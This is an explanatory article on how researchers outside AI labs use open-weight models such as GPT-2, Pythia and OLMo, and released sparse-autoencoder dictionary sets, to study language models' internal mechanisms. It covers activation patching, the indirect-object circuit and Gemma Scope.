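# Open-weight models and released sparse autoencoders in interpretability research outside the AI laboratories

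## What does a researcher need in order to study the inside of a model?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They record the numbers that the network produces on the way to an answer, look for patterns that correspond to something recognisable, and change those numbers to test whether the answer changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic only if it deals with a model's internals and supports its causal claims with such interventions.

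To study the inside of a model, a researcher needs access to the network itself. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not give the public this access to those systems, so outside researchers mostly study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These outsiders include academic, non-profit and independent researchers, as well as companies that work on models they did not train. Many of them also use sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break a model's internal numbers into more readable parts, and these have often been trained and released by another group.

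### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small model common in this research, the list has 512 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

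Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector, compares it with "key" vectors from the positions it can draw on, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the "value" vectors from those positions, each multiplied by its weight. The MLP processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically producing a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

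Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This is useful because a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to the sum.

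Interpretability research needs both a model's parameters, or weights, and its activations. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the vectors the model computes at each layer for each token, and they change with the input.

### What an API leaves out

A closed model runs on its developer's machines, and outsiders reach it through a chat product or an API, which accepts requests from a program and returns the model's replies. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine what scientists can learn from such replies. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. But the researchers know of no closed model since GPT-3 (2020) and Jurassic-1 (2021) that lets users get the probability of any token they choose, and of none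 that gives internal states.

Some simple experiments are impossible without the model's probabilities. Suppose a sentence describes a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test whether the model's predictions reflect what is physically possible, a researcher would compare the probability of "leaves" (odd but possible) with that of "water" (impossible). The model's top answer alone is much less informative, and asking the model to state its probabilities in words does not help, because the stated numbers may not match the computed ones. The reply also comes from a whole product, which may include a hidden system prompt, filters and web search, so an outsider often cannot tell which part caused a behaviour. The company can also update or retire the product.

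The gaps are larger for work on mechanisms. An ordinary API does not provide activations or gradients. Gradients measure how much an output would change if an internal number changed slightly. The user also cannot change an internal value and rerun the model from there, as a standard experiment called activation patching requires. For example, a model should complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The researcher runs the model on a variant with "Vanessa" in Bob's place and saves the activations at one layer. She then runs the original sentence and replaces some of that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the model's prediction moves towards "Vanessa", those activations carried information about the name.

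*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists mechanistic interpretability, gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) among the techniques that an auditor cannot use with access only to a model's inputs and outputs. It also describes an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A company could therefore in principle open its model's internals to outsiders without publishing the weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example, but this service does not give customers access to the model's activations.

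### Degrees of openness

Developers who do publish a model differ in how much they publish, and each addition makes further experiments possible.

| What outsiders can get | Example | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Claude 4 | Test what the system answers |
| Weights | Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 | Record and change activations, compute gradients, fine-tune, train sparse autoencoders |
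| Weights and checkpoints | Some BLOOM models | Follow how a behaviour or mechanism develops during training |
| Weights, checkpoints, data and code | Pythia, OLMo | Relate behaviour to particular training text; retrain the model with one thing changed |

Some studies need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measured the probabilities that Pythia models assign to words at 20 checkpoints, from step 0, before any training, to the final step, 143,000. Most of the early checkpoints were in the first thousand steps. The final weights alone would have allowed only the last of these measurements.

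Some questions require public training data. The developers of Pythia trained every model in the suite on the same text in the same order, and according to *Pythia* (2023) a researcher can link each checkpoint to the exact data the model had processed by then. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used this to study memorisation at seven checkpoints, because a researcher cannot tell whether a model memorised a passage early or late without knowing when the passage appeared. The study did not use Cerebras-GPT, which had public training data but no partially trained checkpoints.

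Training code matters when a researcher wants to repeat the training, for instance with a different random seed to check whether a finding was an accident of one run. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), though otherwise favourable about what open weights do for research, acknowledges that weights are not enough for this. Releases that include everything continue to appear. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its major intermediate checkpoints, its code and a list of all its training datasets, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major training stage.

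Researchers can't rely on the label "open source" to know which parts of a model are available. Many people apply it to Llama, although Meta doesn't publish the training code or, for Llama 2, the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that even the Open Source Initiative's formal definition requires only "sufficiently detailed" information about the data, so a developer can meet it without releasing the complete dataset. "Open-weight" is the safer term because it implies only that the weights are available. For mechanistic work, Michaelov and colleagues judge closed models insufficient and open-weight models "sometimes" sufficient, depending on whether the question also concerns data or training.

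### Why single neurons are hard to read

A researcher with access to a model's activations still has to interpret them. The obvious approach is to look at the text on which each neuron is most active. This sometimes works, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. The individual entries of the residual stream are even harder to interpret. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units. No such operation singles out the entries of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to correspond to a concept.

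The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features (roughly, concepts that it uses) than its activation has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If the model gives each feature its own direction, the directions overlap slightly and the features interfere. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. One of the toy networks had five features and two dimensions. When trained on features that were usually present, it represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two, despite the interference.

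The idea that superposition occurs in large language models is less certain than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, then a researcher might recover the directions by searching for a large set of vectors from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this search by training. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

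$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces a list $f$ of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$, and the function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each number in $f$ by a direction (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. The set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the dictionary's entries latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model is thought to use. The distinction matters because a latent may not match a concept that a person would recognise. The number of latents, $M$, is the SAE's width.

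Training adjusts the matrices and the biases $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the numbers in $f$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. What one would really like to penalise is the count of active latents, whose average per token is known as L0, but a count does not change when the numbers change slightly, so ordinary gradient-based training gets no signal from it.

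Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations represents three concepts (French text, computer code and legal language) by three directions at 120 degrees to one another: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first entry of the activation responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so neither entry is a neuron for a single concept. Suppose also that an SAE has found these directions and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, with all biases at zero. The encoder then takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

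| Concepts present | Activation | Dot products | Latents after ReLU | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Code, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| French and code, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

When only one concept is present, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the SAE recovers the concept exactly. When French and code occur together, each lowers the other's score, and the reconstruction is half the size it should be. The method therefore depends on concepts rarely occurring together, the same sparsity that superposition requires.

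The example also shows why the penalty is needed. Latent values of 3, 1 and 1 reconstruct the activation $(2, 0)$ just as well as 2, 0 and 0, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5 for the first set of values and 0.2 for the second, so training favours the second, in which only the French latent is active. The SAE could halve a latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of its direction and halving its value, so designers fix every direction at length one. The penalty still makes latent values slightly too low. For the French activation, a value of 1.95 gives a total loss of 0.1975, compared with 0.2 for the correct value of 2. Later variants such as TopK and JumpReLU reduce this bias by choosing the active latents with a ranking or a threshold.

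In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing its contribution weakened the prediction of the letter "s", as in "let's", more than any other prediction. They also repeated the Alice and Bob experiment, swapping the values of individual latents. On Pythia-410M, they needed to change fewer latents than principal components (directions found by a standard statistical method) to bring the model's output equally close to its output on the altered sentence. In early layers, descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of latents far better than that of comparison directions. This advantage almost disappeared in the final layer.

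### Weights, computing power and dictionaries

An outsider who wants to do experiments like these needs the model's weights, enough computing power to run it, and dictionaries or the means to train them. Only the developer can supply the weights. Researchers can pay for computing power or use shared facilities. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, run widely used open-weight models and let researchers inspect the models' internal states remotely.

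Training dictionaries took few resources at the scale on which Cunningham and colleagues worked. For the Alice and Bob experiment, they used about 7 million activations from 10,000 documents. But an SAE covers only one site in one layer of one model, so covering a deep network means training many of them, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that SAEs can be orders of magnitude larger than the models they are meant to explain. McDougall and colleagues, who trained such sets at Google, still describe them as resource-intensive compared with simpler tools like probes, small classifiers that detect a chosen concept in the activations. A researcher who has the weights but no dictionary can train probes and patch activations, and Barez and colleagues consider probes the more direct tool for questions about a known concept. However,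 probes require her to name the concept beforehand, and the main attraction of an SAE is that it can find concepts she had not thought to look for.

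## Why did so much work use GPT-2, and what did Pythia add?

OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and it became the usual subject for detailed research on how language models work. Anyone could download the weights. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a researcher with one graphics processor can test all 144 heads separately. It is still a real language model trained on ordinary text, unlike the toy networks of earlier studies.

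The TransformerLens library, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, made the work easier. It loads the weights of GPT-2 and other open models and lets researchers calculate how much each head or MLP contributes to the score of a particular next token. Earlier results also helped, because once one group had described a mechanism in GPT-2 small, others could try new methods on it, knowing roughly what they should find.

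### A circuit for one kind of sentence

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how, and later researchers have returned to this mechanism more often than to any other. The task, called indirect object identification, is the one in the Alice and Bob example. It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

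The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

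Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for the heads that influenced the part they had just explained. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads to everything after it, so researchers can't tell direct influences from indirect ones. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. Then they reran the normal sentence with one head's output taken from the altered version, but let the change travel only along a chosen route, such as from that head to the final scores without passing through other heads. They judged that the route mattered if the logit difference fell sharply.

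The researchers first looked for heads that affected the output directly. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) raised the logit difference, and the researchers called them name movers. On average, these heads placed 59% of their attention on "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers applied the heads' matrices to many names and checked which tokens the result favoured. The original name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

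The researchers next looked for why the name movers attend to "Mary" and ignore "John". They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The four heads attend mostly to the second "John", so they had to get their information about the first one from somewhere else. In a third search, the researchers traced that information to four earlier heads. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which normally continue repeated patterns by raising the score of B after "A B … A". In this circuit, later heads instead use their output to locate the first "John".

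| Head type | Heads described | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 2 | Supply the same information by another route |
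| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" so that the induction heads can find it |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues counted 26 heads in seven classes in the circuit, although the heads they describe in each class add up to 23. They discovered the last class by accident when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the mechanism to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They suspect that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had made the model better able to work with parts missing.

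### Testing whether the circuit was complete

A list of heads with plausible roles may still leave out much of what the model does. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a property they called faithfulness. The backup heads show why faithfulness is too weak a test on its own. If a model contains two separate mechanisms that each solve the task, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful.

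They therefore added a test of completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $K$ any set of heads from the circuit. The incompleteness score

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

compares the circuit and the model after both have lost the heads in $K$. In the example with two mechanisms, removing the known one leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still succeeds, so the score is large. A complete circuit would have a small score for every possible $K$.

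A set of 26 heads has over 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. The researchers then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the score worse, and reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers could not say what the heads had in common. They acknowledge in the paper that the circuit failed this test, the hardest they gave it.

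The faithfulness figure looks weaker still beside the result for a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit, even though it failed when the researchers removed whole classes of heads. The tests also left the MLPs untouched. The model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so they must do something the circuit does not explain.

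The circuit did support a correct prediction about behaviour. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone might have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

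### Facts and neuron labels in GPT-2 XL

Other researchers focused on the MLPs in GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the layers that supply a fact learned in training and changed the fact by editing an MLP's weights there. They also tried this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model. Their test set, CounterFact, pairs each of almost 22,000 prompts with a true and a false completion, and later studies have reused it.

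In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read passages of text together with a neuron's activations and proposed a description, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then predicted the neuron's activations on text, given only the description. The description's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

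Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, received a label that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote, and the method worked less well on larger models. Many of the low scores are probably due to polysemantic neurons, which a short phrase cannot describe.

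High-scoring labels can also be inadequate, because a label can predict when a neuron is active without describing what the neuron does in the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested the labels in two ways. One test checked whether a neuron responds to all the text its label describes and to no other text. The other intervened on the neuron to check whether it carries the concept in the model's computation. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal support.

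Cunningham and colleagues used the same scoring method for the SAE latents they found in Pythia. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, GPT-4's label for one, the letter "W" and words beginning with it, scored 0.55, and a label about legal terms scored 0.19. A vague label, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, meaning its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the real activations. In early layers, SAE latents scored higher on average than directions found by other methods, based on 150 latents or directions per method. By layer 4, one of those methods, independent component analysis, scored about as well. The researchers note that GPT-4 received only the text that activates a latent, and that latents in late layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output. For example, one late latent responds to text inside parentheses and predicts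 the closing parenthesis.

### Pythia and the study of training

All of these GPT-2 studies examined fully trained networks. OpenAI published only one checkpoint for each size and did not publish the training text, so nobody could study how the indirect-object circuit formed during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed *Pythia* (2023) to make such studies possible. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from steps 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps up to 143,000, or about 300 billion tokens. By comparison, the model with the fewest checkpoints in BLOOM, another open family, had eight.

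Because the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, a difference between a small and a large model at the same step can't come from the training data. GPT-2 doesn't allow this comparison. Researchers can also return to an earlier Pythia checkpoint, change the text that follows and train again from there. EleutherAI did this for the last 7% and the last 21% of training, making most of the gendered pronouns feminine, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark. Another case study found a correlation between how well models answered questions and how common the questions' terms were in the training text, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters and only after step 65,000. The final checkpoints alone would have shown the correlation but not how late it appeared.

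The indirect-object circuit was an obvious candidate for such a study. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at successive checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Path patching every component at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used a faster, gradient-based estimate of each connection's importance. They then kept the smallest set of connections that retained 80% of the model's performance.

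Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers followed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, and the models began to solve the task then or just afterwards. Larger models did not acquire name movers sooner. This timing supports the idea that these heads produce the ability. With only the finished model, researchers can test that idea only by removing the heads.

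More surprisingly, one head in Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed the same. To check whether the procedure itself had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect at each step of the circuit came from the expected type of head. The share generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The procedure had stayed the same, even though different heads carried it out. A published list of head numbers therefore describes one checkpoint, but the account of what the heads do may still apply at later ones.

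The Pythia circuits also resembled the one in GPT-2 small, with some differences. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name, whereas similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong one. Pythia-160M uses no duplicate-token heads. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits might not be as stable on harder tasks, which models could solve in more ways.

### More seeds and another family

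Each original Pythia model came from one training run, so any of these findings could have depended on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, bringing each size to ten runs and adding about 7,000 checkpoints. Another group had done something similar for GPT-2 in 2021, releasing ten new training runs at two sizes, each with 600 checkpoints.

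The fifty runs were mostly alike. Accuracy rose at about the same point, after roughly 1,000 steps, which is also when induction heads form. Probes found similar linguistic information in the activations of different runs. Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers and had sudden spikes in the training loss.

Agreement was weaker on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models of the same size, using a measure on which 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By the end of training, the score was about 0.5, so two runs can reach similar accuracy and still get different questions right. They did not map circuits in each run, so it remains open whether each of the ten seeds produces a different version of the indirect-object circuit.

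OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a newer model family that offers the same kind of access. OLMo 1B processed about 3 trillion tokens in training, ten times as many as Pythia. Tigges and colleagues left OLMo out of their 2024 study because some of its checkpoints were missing. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared ten checkpoints each from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a related model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

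Xu's results on induction heads agree with the turnover in Pythia-160M. Two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were already recognisable within the first 2% of training, but many other heads in the early circuit later dropped out. Only about a third of the heads that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Removing heads from the model showed that the dropouts that had become duplicate-token heads still supported the behaviour, although Xu's test for induction heads no longer identified them.

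The timing looks less universal once OLMo is included. Its induction circuit appeared at 23 billion tokens, compared with about 2 billion in Pythia, although the two studies used different tests for an induction head. The families also differ in how they develop attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token, whatever it is. The share of these heads rose gradually in Pythia 1B but jumped from 7% to 70% in OLMo 1B between consecutive sampled checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu treats the comparison between Pythia and OLMo as isolating the effect of the training text, which seems too strong, since the two also differ in architectural details and length of training. OLMo's public checkpoints start at 2 billion tokens and OLMoE's at 20 billion, so Pythia is still the better subject for studying the earliest stage of training.

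### GPT-2 and Pythia in recent work

GPT-2 small still appears in papers from 2026, often as a case where researchers already know much of the answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to look for sparse features associated with the model's mistakes, and chose the indirect-object task partly because earlier work had mapped the attention heads involved. The model got 79.7% of the prompts right in that study. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted a success whenever the correct name scored higher than the other name, even if a third word scored higher than both.

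Familiarity has also started to make it harder to evaluate AI systems that carry out interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit, which names the main head types, gives specific head numbers and cites published work (wrongly crediting it to Anthropic; Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research). An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be repeating what it learned in training.

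A 2025 replication is better evidence of how well conclusions from these models hold up. The original study, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can either recall the fact ("Apple") or copy the false statement ("Google"). It reported that a few attention heads largely decide the outcome in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. The two heads it identified in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, are ones that Wang and colleagues had labelled negative name movers, and this connection is visible only because both groups studied the same network.

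In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) first checked the original dataset, which was supposed to contain only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. For GPT-2 small, that was true of only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After rebuilding the dataset, they reproduced the main results on both models. They did not find support for the claim that Pythia 6.9B holds the factual information at the position of the subject ("iPhone"), and they point out that the original results did not support it either. The final experiments for all models took 57 hours on a single graphics processor, so a university group can run checks of this kind.

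The conclusions weakened when the researchers changed the conditions. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned either vehicles or computers and electronics, and in some categories the subject's name already contained the correct answer. The original study had proposed shifting the balance between the true and false answers by multiplying certain heads' attention to the false one, but this did not work for topics that were rare in its dataset. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, so that the model could no longer repeat the first, the false answer's score dropped markedly. They also ran the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, and found much less specialisation. One head contributed heavily to the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over several heads.

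## What is in the released dictionary sets, and what did they cost?

Dotsinski and colleagues could repeat their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B because tests on attention heads need only a model's weights. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to carry over to a new model, because following a concept through all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes at least 32 of them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that SAE studies of modern models had usually covered the residual stream at just one layer. Several of those studies also used closed models, which made it hard for others to build on them. Since 2024, companies and academic groups have published dictionary sets, collections of SAEs that cover many layers of one model or model family, so that other researchers don't have to train their own.

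### The first sets, for GPT-2 small

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom, one of the two publishers of TransformerLens, released *GPT2 Small SAEs*, with one dictionary for the residual stream at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents, 32 times the 768 entries in the residual stream. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, using the ReLU encoder and the $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$ penalty from the first section.

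Other groups soon released more dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* released a set for the output of every attention layer. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and the text that activates them, lists three more releases between May and July 2024 on its *GPT2-Small* page, from Apollo Research, OpenAI and Bloom. Apollo Research trained its set end to end, a method that rewards an SAE for preserving the language model's predictions as well as, or instead of, the model's activations.

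*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) comes with eight SAEs for a single site, the residual stream at layer 8. Their widths double at each step from 768 to 98,304, so researchers can compare how small and large dictionaries represent the same activations.

### Choosing which latents are active

The penalty in Bloom's SAEs has the flaw that the French example showed, which is that it makes the active latents slightly too weak. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active latents instead. If $z = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the list of scores that the encoder gives the latents, a TopK SAE computes

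$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

The loss contains only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the active values. The researcher also chooses the sparsity directly. Setting $k = 50$ gives an L0 of 50, whereas with the older penalty she would have to try several values of $\lambda$ to get the L0 she wants.

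Google's dictionary sets use another rule, JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

Here $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents, so the penalty doesn't depend on how strong they are. The two rules can give different results even when they have the same L0. Suppose an SAE has four latents, and compare what each rule keeps on two tokens:

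| Scores | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, every threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 | 3.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 3.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 0.1 | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 0.1 | 1.4, 1.3, 0, 0 | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 0 |

In this two-token example, TopK and JumpReLU both keep an average of two latents per token. TopK must keep exactly two for every token, so it includes a weak latent on the simple first token and drops a fairly strong one on the complicated second token. JumpReLU can keep one latent for the first token and three for the second.

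JumpReLU is harder to train because its penalty is a count of active latents, which gives gradient-based training no signal. Lieberum and colleagues instead estimate the effect of moving a threshold from the scores in a narrow band around it. If many scores fall in the band, raising the threshold slightly would switch the latent off on many tokens. Widening the band makes the estimate steadier but more biased, and if the band is very narrow, the estimate is too noisy to train the thresholds at all.

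In *Llama Scope* (2024), He, Shu and colleagues at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes combined the two rules by training with TopK and then replacing the ranking with a threshold, set so that $k$ latents are active on average. At the three layers where they compared TopK and ReLU SAEs, the TopK SAEs had an L0 of 50, down from around 150 for ReLU, and reconstructed the activations at least as well.

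Wide dictionaries can also have many dead latents, which stop responding to any text during training and waste the computing power spent on them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second training task. In this task, the dead latents are trained to reconstruct what the active ones miss, which gives them a training signal again.

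### Dictionaries for every layer

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 for Gemma 2, its family of open-weight models. The set covers three sites in every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The models have 26 and 42 layers respectively, so two widths at each site give $(26 + 42) \times 3 \times 2 = 408$ SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of these several times at different levels of sparsity, so the full release contains more than 2,000. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the release includes only one width, for the residual stream at three of the 46 layers.

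The standard widths are about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs of six widths, from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, at one middle layer of each model, and went up to about a million latents at three layers. They used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs, 16 billion for the million-latent ones and 8 billion for the rest. Four billion tokens is 13 times what Bloom used for GPT-2 small.

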